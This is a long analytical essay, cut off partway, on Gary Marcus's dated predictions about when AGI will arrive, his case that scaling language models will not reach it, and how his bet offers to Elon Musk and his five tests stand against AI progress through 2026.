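# Gary Marcus on when AGI will arrive and why scaling language models will not produce it

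## When has Marcus said AGI will arrive?

Gary Marcus has argued for years that artificial general intelligence is not close, and that companies will not reach it by making today's language models larger. He is a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of how companies now build artificial intelligence. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought, and his books include *Rebooting AI*, written with Ernest Davis, and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024).

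Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with the breadth of a human mind, rather than a program that only plays chess or predicts how proteins fold. More precise definitions vary. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in an email that Marcus (2024) published, defined it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. Two years earlier, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus had defined it as intelligence that is "flexible and general", and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human being. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who coined the term in its current use, said he was happy with Marcus's definition.

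Reliability is an important part of Marcus's definition of AGI. A system that proves hard theorems but sometimes makes things up might meet Kurzweil's definition but not Marcus's. Marcus doesn't require AGI to be sentient. In a published conversation with Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, he gave the *Star Trek* computer and C-3PO as examples of AGI, whether or not anyone would call them sentient.

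A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving such a model by adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) while keeping the method broadly the same. In the Fortune article *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been staked on scaling and said that it had failed to produce AGI.

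### The dated statements

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus replied with an open letter offering to bet against it. Marcus wrote that seven years "might well not be enough" to invent the missing techniques and get them out of the laboratory. He did not give a probability. In June 2024 Ray Kurzweil wrote to Marcus that he still expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus answered that he stood by his own prediction.

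Marcus was more optimistic than Booch in their undated conversation, which took place in early 2023, judging by its references to current events. Booch thought AGI was a few generations away. Marcus thought it would come eventually, and "quite possibly before the end of this century". He compared AI to genetics, which made no progress while people believed that genes were made of protein. Then Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944, Watson and Crick had its structure by 1953, and by 1983 Kary Mullis had a method for copying it at will. Marcus argued that AI might move as fast once somebody has the right ideas. Even if the field still needs seven discoveries and makes only one a decade, he reasoned, it would reach AGI within 75 years.

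The number seven is an illustration, not an estimate, and the argument assumes that humanity does not blow itself up and that researchers confront the limits of LLMs. Marcus guessed that a substantial part of the field would be looking elsewhere within five years. In the same conversation, he mentioned 27 January 2062 as an example of an arrival date, not as a forecast. He doesn't think AGI will arrive on a single day, because he expects machines to become gradually more reliable and more general, with physical reasoning improving before psychological reasoning.

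Marcus has never said that AGI will never arrive. In December 2025 he told an audience that LLMs were laying the groundwork for it, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). An episode description for the podcast Keen On America quotes him as saying that "of course we are getting to AGI eventually". The description also gives dates, in the words of the host, Andrew Keen, rather than as a quotation from Marcus: not 2027, perhaps not even 2050, but certainly by 2100.

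Marcus came closest to giving a probability in *Where Is A.I. Taking Us?* (2026), a New York Times survey of eight experts. Asked for his biggest bet about the next five years, he said there was "no way" AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 and that it would "most likely not" arrive by the end of 2032. Later, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he doubted Musk's new forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In Dubai in December, he called the absence of AGI in 2027 his "number one prediction" (translated from Turkish), according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

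The table also includes the AGI entries from two of his yearly lists of predictions.

| Date | Venue | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Marcus, open letter to Musk | No AGI in 2029, with an offer to bet | 2029 |
| Early 2023 | Marcus, conversation with Booch | AGI eventually, "quite possibly" this century | 2100, as a possibility |
| June 2024 | Marcus, Substack | Stands by no AGI by 2029 | 2029 |
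| New Year 2025 | Marcus, yearly predictions | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 |
| Undated, after his 2024 book | Keen On America, podcast | Not in 2027, perhaps not by 2050, but by 2100 (host's paraphrase) | 2027; 2100 |
| December 2025 | Marcus, yearly predictions | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 |
| February 2026 | The New York Times, survey | "No way" by the end of 2027, "most likely not" by the end of 2032 | End of 2027; end of 2032 |
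| September 2026 | Marcus, Substack | Doubts that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| December 2026 | Anadolu Ajansı, GITEX summit, Dubai | No AGI in 2027 | End of 2027 |

### What the dates leave open

Most of these claims take the form "not by year X", so anyone can check them once the year is over and people agree on what would have counted as AGI. The claim about 2100 takes the opposite form, "by year X", and today's readers are unlikely to live long enough to check it. Marcus does not give a median (the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not) or a percentage in any of these statements.

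Some secondary sites have supplied a date for him. Longterm Wiki's *Gary Marcus* lists his estimate as "2050+", with medium confidence, and dates it to 2023. In the Booch conversation, from about that time, Marcus talked of 75 years and the end of the century, and 2050 did not come up. In the same exchange, Booch described Marcus as expecting AGI "within a few decades", much sooner than anything Marcus committed to there.

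His words give rough bounds. "No way" by the end of 2027 must mean a probability close to zero. "Most likely not" by the end of 2032 means less than one half, so his median arrival date falls after 2032. If Keen's paraphrase is accurate, it also falls before 2100. That window spans nearly seventy years. Medians of 2035 and 2090 would both be consistent with everything he has said, though they would call for very different preparations.

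Marcus's deadlines have moved, but he seldom chose them, so they don't show whether his expected date has moved too. Musk picked 2029 and, in his latest forecast, the end of 2027, which is also when Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, falls due. Marcus's yearly lists cover only the coming year, and even 2032 is close to the horizon of the question the newspaper had asked. One comparison hints that his view has softened. In 2022 he was ready to stake $100,000 on a date seven and a half years off, while in early 2026, looking almost seven years ahead, he wrote "most likely". But people may word a wager and a survey answer differently, he gave no number either time, and he has not withdrawn the 2029 prediction, so there is little evidence of a change beyond that hint.

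Other forecasters have given medians or probabilities, which makes changes in their views easier to track. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with long timelines, and gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The two questions may differ slightly, but a reader can see roughly how far Erdil has moved and in which direction. Legg, who approved Marcus's definition, has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

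What people call a "long" timeline has become shorter during this debate. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the change in April 2025 (Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*). She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 or so. One 2016 post took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. By 2025, someone who expected human-level AI in the 2030s counted as a sceptic, though Toner thought that prospect should be jarring.

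Marcus is hard to place in this history because his talk of 2100 belongs to the older kind of scepticism, but his survey answer, taken literally, does not. Someone who thinks AGI "most likely" will not arrive by 2032 could still give it a 30% chance of arriving by then, which would have been a radical view in 2016. Nothing suggests that Marcus gives it 30%, but his published wording does not rule it out, and describing him as having long timelines is less informative than it once was.

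### His yearly predictions and their grades

Marcus also publishes forecasts for the coming year and grades his old ones. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged his main technical and commercial forecasts for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with OpenAI's o3 model as a possible exception. He also wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion.

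For 2025, Marcus put seventeen forecasts under "high confidence", six under "medium" and two under "low". In December 2025 he counted sixteen of the seventeen as correct. That is a good score, but in nine of the seventeen he predicted that something already true would continue: modest profits, light regulation in the United States, copyright lawsuits, driverless cars in only a modest number of cities. In three of those nine, he said that unreliability, hallucinations (confident false statements) and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" generative AI, and it is unclear how rare made-up answers would have to become to prove that false. Only two of the seventeen contain a numerical threshold. The score also leaves out the eight forecasts he was less sure of, such as that the valuations of the major AI companies could start to fall in 2025.

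Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus said flatly that it would not happen. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by Jessica Taylor, marks Musk's forecast "mostly false" but notes that the uneven abilities of current systems make it difficult to judge. Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet by the end of 2025. Taylor marked this correct, judging that AI could perhaps manage the reading-comprehension task but not any four. She found that the forecasts about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, but cautioned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it.

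The prediction "no AGI this year" is correct every year until AGI arrives, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 will have the same record until then as one who expects it in 2095. A run of these correct predictions counts against people who predicted AGI in 2025, but it doesn't show which of the later forecasts is more accurate.

In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt published a much larger grading exercise, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. He extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had put on Substack since May 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT score them. Marcus scored as more right than wrong on the claims that could be checked against evidence, and his specific, technical claims scored best.

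The method is weak, as Goldblatt conceded in a Hacker News thread on the dataset. No human verified the verdicts, and Claude, itself a language model, scored the individual posts on its own judgment, without a published table of evidence. Goldblatt replied that the two sets of scores agreed on the clearest clusters of claims, those about security flaws and about a financial bubble, and that anyone could spot-check the rest. One critic in the thread complained that Marcus pairs claims nobody disputes, such as that LLMs make mistakes, with grand ones nobody can refute, such as a crash at some unstated time. Better scoring would not fix this problem. A tally that gives every claim equal weight will make the record of anyone who writes that way look better than it is. Readers would have to check the posts to judge whether Marcus does. Another commenter, who had listened to him, thought he had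 tracked the state of AI very well.

His list for 2026 was shorter, with "six or seven" items. The first was that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Taylor's collection for 2025 includes some who had, among them the programmer Victor Taelin, who thought AGI in 2026 more likely than not, and Musk, who was sure of digital superintelligence by 2026 at the latest. Marcus also expected domestic robots to remain "all demo and very little product", work on alternatives to LLMs to escalate, and AI to become an issue in the American midterm elections. Finally, he expected his predictions to be less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become more open-minded and so harder to forecast.

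## Why does he say that scaling language models will not produce AGI?

Marcus was arguing against scaling before ChatGPT was released. His argument starts from the fact that neural networks learn from examples, so they do well where examples are plentiful and worse where they are scarce. His 2022 open letter to Musk contains one of his clearest versions of the argument.

Training data contain many examples of everyday situations but few or none of outliers, which are very rare situations. People mostly try a system on ordinary situations, so it looks closer to finished than it is. Marcus likes to illustrate this with driverless cars, which he described in 2016 as terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but poor in snow or rain. Shortly before he wrote to Musk, a Tesla in "summon" mode had hit a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. A person who has never seen a jet in a car's path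 can still work out that the car should not hit it. Marcus thought that nobody had a robust solution to the problem of outliers, though he did not call it unsolvable.

He also argued that intelligence has many parts, and that seeing a colour, planning a holiday and understanding a sentence work in different ways. He wrote that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) was good at recognising objects but much weaker at planning, reading and understanding language. He had been using the same pie chart of these abilities for about five years, and he thought the situation had hardly changed.

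Neural networks are also hard to fix. Programmers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but nobody can do that with a neural network. Developers instead add data, retrain and test again, and fixing one fault may cause another. Marcus doubted that anyone could build AGI this way, and he knew of no good proposal for a better method.

He concluded that AGI needs other tools alongside neural networks, above all symbols. In the equation y = 3x + 2, the symbol x can stand for any number, so the rule works equally well for numbers nobody has tried. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs are called neurosymbolic AI. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) adds two more requirements. A system must represent structure, so that "horse rides astronaut" differs systematically from "astronaut rides horse",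 and it must keep records that distinguish individuals from kinds. Marcus warned in 2001 that networks without such records would overgeneralise, and he regards hallucinations as the result. He also wants world models, which are explicit representations of a changing situation that a system can update and reason about.

The argument depends mostly on outliers, because if training could teach networks to handle unfamiliar cases, Marcus's other complaints would matter much less. He accepts that the argument is inductive, inferring a probable limit from persistent failures. When Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described him as treating GPT's failures as proof, Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) that they were only evidence. In the same reply, he gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift (Alexander had said 60%) and an 80% chance that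 symbols will have to be part of the mix (Alexander had said 34%). He put the odds of reaching AGI by scaling the existing kinds of network alone at less than 20%.

### From 2018 to "Game over"

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, which is useful alongside other tools but doesn't replace them. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued more narrowly against the idea that scale is all you need. He said that more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would not fix reasoning errors, hallucinations or misalignment. A month later, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman tweeted an image that the company's newly released generator, DALL-E 2, had made from the prompt "deep learning hitting a wall". In both pieces Marcus called for a hybrid of deep learning and symbol manipulation, though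 critics often thought he wanted to end deep learning.

By October 2025, Marcus thought the argument was over. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, he listed recent developments that he called devastating for hopes that LLMs would soon lead to AGI. Some of them support his view much more strongly than others.

The best of them is a paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem at length before answering, on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of rings between pegs without ever putting a larger ring on a smaller one. The models failed at eight rings. The shortest solution for eight rings takes 255 moves, so the puzzle tests whether a model can carry out many steps without a mistake, as well as whether it understands the problem. The researchers had also barred the models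 from writing code, and Marcus acknowledged that another group got much better results by letting models like o3 use it. The paper is therefore evidence mainly about LLMs without tools.

Marcus also cited GPT-5, which he considered late and disappointing. One such release is weak evidence of a general limit, and the results of 2026 have weakened it further.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has thanked Marcus for his critiques of LLMs and agreed with them. But he told Nature that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element, as Marcus proposes, is "probably a mistake". Sutton is known for the "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

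Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, said that AGI was a decade away. His estimate supports the claim that AGI is not imminent, but a date around 2035 doesn't show that getting there requires a method other than scaling language models.

Later events have undercut the last item. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly disputed an OpenAI researcher's exaggerated claims about AI and mathematics. Within a year, OpenAI's models were solving hundreds of open problems.

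### Three versions of the claim

Marcus holds three versions of the claim that scaling LLMs will not produce AGI, some more firmly than others. The first is about pretraining alone. The second also covers LLMs trained further to reason at length, by reinforcement learning that rewards successful answers. The third extends to LLMs that use outside tools, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker.

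Marcus is most certain that scaling up pretraining alone will not produce AGI. In 2022 he said he would change his mind if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3, with nothing added, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if that happened. Nobody is likely to run the experiment, because developers now add reinforcement learning and tools. They may have come to agree with him, or just found cheaper ways to improve their models.

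Marcus cites the Apple paper to extend the claim to reasoning models. A model that solved long, unfamiliar problems in many fields as reliably as a careful person, with its tools switched off, would refute him. However, he could claim part of the credit for such a model, because he regards searching through several solutions and combining the results as techniques borrowed from symbolic AI, and he suspects that developers also train models on data generated by symbolic rules.

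He makes a more cautious claim about LLMs with tools. He wrote in 2025 that adding a code interpreter to an LLM has value, but that whether it leads to AGI is "a different matter", and that leaving LLMs at the core "may be a mistake". Refuting this claim would require a single system, built from an LLM and tools, that met his definition of AGI, including human-level reliability. This version of his argument matters most in 2026 because it covers the agents that companies sell.

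### What counts as neurosymbolic?

In spring 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points and IF-THEN conditions nested twelve deep. He argued that this was classical symbolic AI, and that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a post on X that May, Marcus (2026) cited 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success a complete vindication of what he had said since 2001.

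One objection is that almost everything is neurosymbolic by this standard. Marcus says that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation, so any LLM inside an app might qualify. If the label fits every product, it doesn't explain why one is better than another. Marcus made the same complaint when Alexander proposed a bet about whether AGI would be a "deep learning based model". He answered that the phrase could cover any hybrid and might not exclude any serious approach.

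Part of his reply concerns what the word "neurosymbolic" means. He quotes François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, who says that an LLM combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic and that the definition is universally accepted. In May 2026, someone asked Marcus why he saw the labs' use of such tools as a failure. Marcus answered that he didn't, and that the trend vindicated him.

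The record at least shows that Marcus did not invent his broad definition of "neurosymbolic" after the fact. In 2022 he was already calling MRKL, a system from the company AI21 that connects a language model to outside tools, explicitly neurosymbolic. He also wrote then that using LLMs as one component of a larger architecture, with a memory for symbolic propositions, should count as a paradigm shift. He also had real opponents, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told an audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

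The leaked file shows that Claude Code has a symbolic part, but not how much that part contributes to making it good. One test would be to run a much older model inside the same software. If it did nearly as well, Marcus would be right about the cause, but if it did far worse, the improvement would owe a lot to the model. His chart of xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025 is closer to such a test. On a hard set of exam questions, extra training compute was bringing diminishing returns, while tools raised the scores sharply. That is good evidence that tools help a given model, but it doesn't show how a weaker model would do with the same tools.

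### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

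Few people had expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that one might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He reasoned that an AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to guide it for months. He also argued that the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that has no counterpart in medicine, business or robotics. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and led to little outside chess.

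Marcus is right about the guidance in this case. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine and steering the work to the right setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested how long a crucial chain of constructions should be. An earlier attempt also supports Marcus. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude, asked to tackle the hypothesis, could not resolve it but found a new related result.

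However, AI does not always need human guidance to do mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026). People chose the problems, and the model solved or made progress on around 9% of them, but nobody guided it through the proofs.

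Ten days later, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input ("A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", Anthropic, October 2026). The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. The new algorithm solves it in less than exponential time, which many computer scientists had assumed was impossible.

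Marcus's point about Lean is partly right. Lean checks proofs, and a checker that catches every error greatly helps a system that makes them. But checking a proof is different from having the idea, and Alpöge describes the formalization as something he and Claude had "also" done. Mathlib supplied the foundations and the exact statement of the hypothesis, but a great deal was missing. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules in the proof, against 8,322 files from Mathlib. The Xena Project (November 2026) reports in "...and the proof is checked in Lean" that only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with checkable code. The model may have used a checker for the others too, but most of the papers don't rest on one.

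Marcus called the proof "hardly elegant" because it ran to 250,000 pages, a number he took from Alpöge's announcement. The day after Marcus's post, Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than a two-hundredth of the original. It passed every check that Rubinstein (2026) ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, which was a fair caution at the time. Mathematicians are still working out which of its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

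The lesson of Deep Blue may still apply to Claude, even though Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude can write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Williams suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including the work of improving AI. Both could be right, since wedding plans are hard to test. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far that prediction looks correct.

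### Freelance projects and easy questions

Work that a proof checker can't verify helps show whether LLMs with tools are becoming general. In "Remote Labor Index", Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

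This number is the hardest to square with the Deep Blue comparison, because the improvement came in many kinds of paid work rather than in a game or a proof. But the agent still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five, and clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer with that record. By this measure, the best agent lacks the human reliability that Marcus's definition requires.

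Language models show the same weakness on easy questions. "Humanity's First Exam" (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. This is close to what Marcus has described since before ChatGPT, a system that solves a problem and then fails on a slight variation of it, though the 86% average shows that the weakness is much smaller than it was.

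The types of errors fit his argument less well. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. In 2022 Marcus had rated perception as the relative strength of deep learning, and reading and language as weaknesses. He also said that understanding whole scenes was far from solved, and that part of his assessment has proved more accurate.

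In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Marcus explains the mathematical results in a similar way. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the freelance scores suggest that AI is improving at open-ended work too, from a lower base.

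### How long would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander argued that even if Marcus is right that AGI needs a new paradigm, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. In its usual form, a situation that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least t more years. It therefore has a one-in-four chance of ending within T/3 years and a one-in-two chance of ending within T years.

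The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared nine years earlier, in 2017, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. It gives the same chance of an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, within about five years. He adds that the labs already own enormous computing power, so they could scale up a new idea much faster than they scaled the transformer.

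The rule is crude, and its answer depends on the milestone chosen. Starting from the multi-layer networks of 1967, which are also on Alexander's list, it gives a 25% chance within about twenty years. Marcus also thinks that more than one advance is missing. His 2020 article *The Next Decade in AI* set out four parts of a better approach, and in April 2026 he wrote that the first, the neurosymbolic one, had arrived and that the other three would follow in time. If those three arrive one after another at the same pace, six years each, the last would come in the mid-2040s. But researchers can work on all three at once, and they now have AI to help them.

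## What did Marcus offer to bet Elon Musk, and how do his five tests stand?

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet against him, and a day later published the open letter with his terms and a stake of $100,000. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had suggested using Long Bets, a website for public wagers.

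The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa was the first to match Marcus's stake, and within days contributions from others had brought the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Kevin Kelly, a writer and co-founder of Long Bets, offered to host the bet alongside an older, related one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, and the conference World Summit AI offered to stage a debate. Marcus told VentureBeat (2022) that Musk's silence did not surprise him and that he would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line".

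Musk never replied, so there is no bet and nobody will owe anything in 2029. The offer was a public prediction that Marcus was willing to back with money.

### The five tests

Marcus wanted practical criteria because he thought "AGI" was too vague to bet on. He adapted five predictions that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had written for someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting website. Marcus put them in order, from the easiest for most people to those that need expertise. In 2029, he predicted, AI will not be able to:

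1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, going beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert user, without just gluing together existing libraries;
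5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

Marcus loses the bet if AI passes at least three of the five tests; otherwise he wins. In June 2024 he clarified that a single system must pass all three, because three separate systems would not count as general.

We can infer little from the offer about how confident Marcus was. At equal stakes of $100,000, a bettor with a 50% chance of winning would break even on average. If Marcus expected to make money, he thought his chance was better than that, but he could have put it at 55% or at 99%. He also had a motive besides profit, as he and Wadhwa wrote that they wanted public figures who hype AI to stand by their claims.

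In *Mantic Monday* (2022), Scott Alexander reported that forecasters on Metaculus thought Musk would probably win, and joked that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to profit by taking his place. By late 2024, forecasters there gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of the tests before 2030. If they were right, a $500,000 bet on Musk's side would have had an expected gain of $460,000. But the title of their question does not include a requirement that a single system pass the tests, so they may have been forecasting something easier than what Marcus now requires.

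### The 2024 offer

In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million against Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million moments later.

The second offer was far safer for Marcus than the first. Under the 2022 offer, Musk would win even if AI failed two of the five tests. This time Marcus needed to find only one kind of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He explained a few days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, that he thought there might be thousands. His examples included writing legal briefs with no invented cases and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. He wrote that he wouldn't take the bet either in Musk's position. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the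 bet and got no answer.

Marcus would have won easily, since the best AI agent that autumn still fell short on almost all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported that by that December Musk was saying his company xAI might achieve AGI in 2026. In August 2026, Musk moved his prediction to the end of 2027. Marcus repeated his $1 million offer and again heard nothing.

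### Films and novels

AI may already pass the novel test, depending on how many errors the test allows. In late 2024, forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of passing it before 2030, and the same chance of passing the film test, according to Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*.

A fair test needs a new book, because a model asked why Lady Macbeth washes her hands can draw on centuries of published commentary without working anything out. *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, was therefore meant to use a novel published after the model's training. The model would get the full text and then answer questions about it. Alexander had interpreted Marcus's test the same way.

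The comments under that question include a small example of progress. One user gave ChatGPT a short story in which a man walks past a mental hospital every day and hears the patients chanting "10, 10, 10". He looks through a hole in the fence, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11". ChatGPT called the story a playful reminder about perception and said the numbers had no particular meaning. In early 2025 another user tried DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which explained that the patients were counting their victims. That answer goes beyond the literal text, but the story is a version of an old joke that might have been in R1's training data, and a paragraph is much easier to follow than a novel.

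Marcus appears to think that AI still fails the film and novel tests. In September 2026 he wrote that it had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, which include versions of both tests. He did not give an example of a novel or film on which a current model had failed.

The word "reliably" may partly explain his verdict. On Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy questions described earlier, even the best models did clearly worse when they had to be right every time. A model with a similar record on novels would impress most readers, but Marcus could still call it unreliable. Readers also disagree about some books. One sceptic on Manifold proposed asking who the protagonist of Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is, a question critics have argued about for decades.

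Films are harder to judge because they also test perception, which accounted for most of the errors on that exam. Marcus does not rule out giving the model a transcript, which could be enough to follow a talkative drama but not a silent comedy. The stricter test in his 2024 list requires the AI to watch a mainstream film it has not seen before, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise the film without making anything up. The most useful evidence would come from new films and questions whose answers appear only on the screen.

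### Cooking

AI is furthest from passing the cooking test. Marcus based it on a benchmark from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. A competent cook must do much more. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that every home is different and has its own dangers, whereas roads follow much the same design from town to town. He expected a general domestic robot to need far more intelligence than a driverless car.

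Progress in language models has not yet produced such a robot. When Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2026 about Musk's plans for humanoid robots, Brooks replied that no deployed humanoid was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. His claim did not cover laboratory prototypes, and it was about productivity in general rather than cooking. Still, a robot that could cook in any kitchen would be worth a lot of money, so companies would have every reason to sell it. In Barnett's question *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which dates from well before the latest models, forecasters gave such a cook a 27% chance of existing before 2030.

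Critics object that this test measures hardware as well as intelligence. An AI could understand exactly how to make an omelette and fail because no available robot hand can crack an egg without crushing it. The objection is correct, but Marcus's rule largely answers it, because an AI can skip the cooking test and win by passing three of the other four. Marcus and Brundage later reused those four in their own bet and left out the cooking test.

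### Code

AI agents now write programs far longer than 10,000 lines. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He wrote that Claude Code had run on the new version since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

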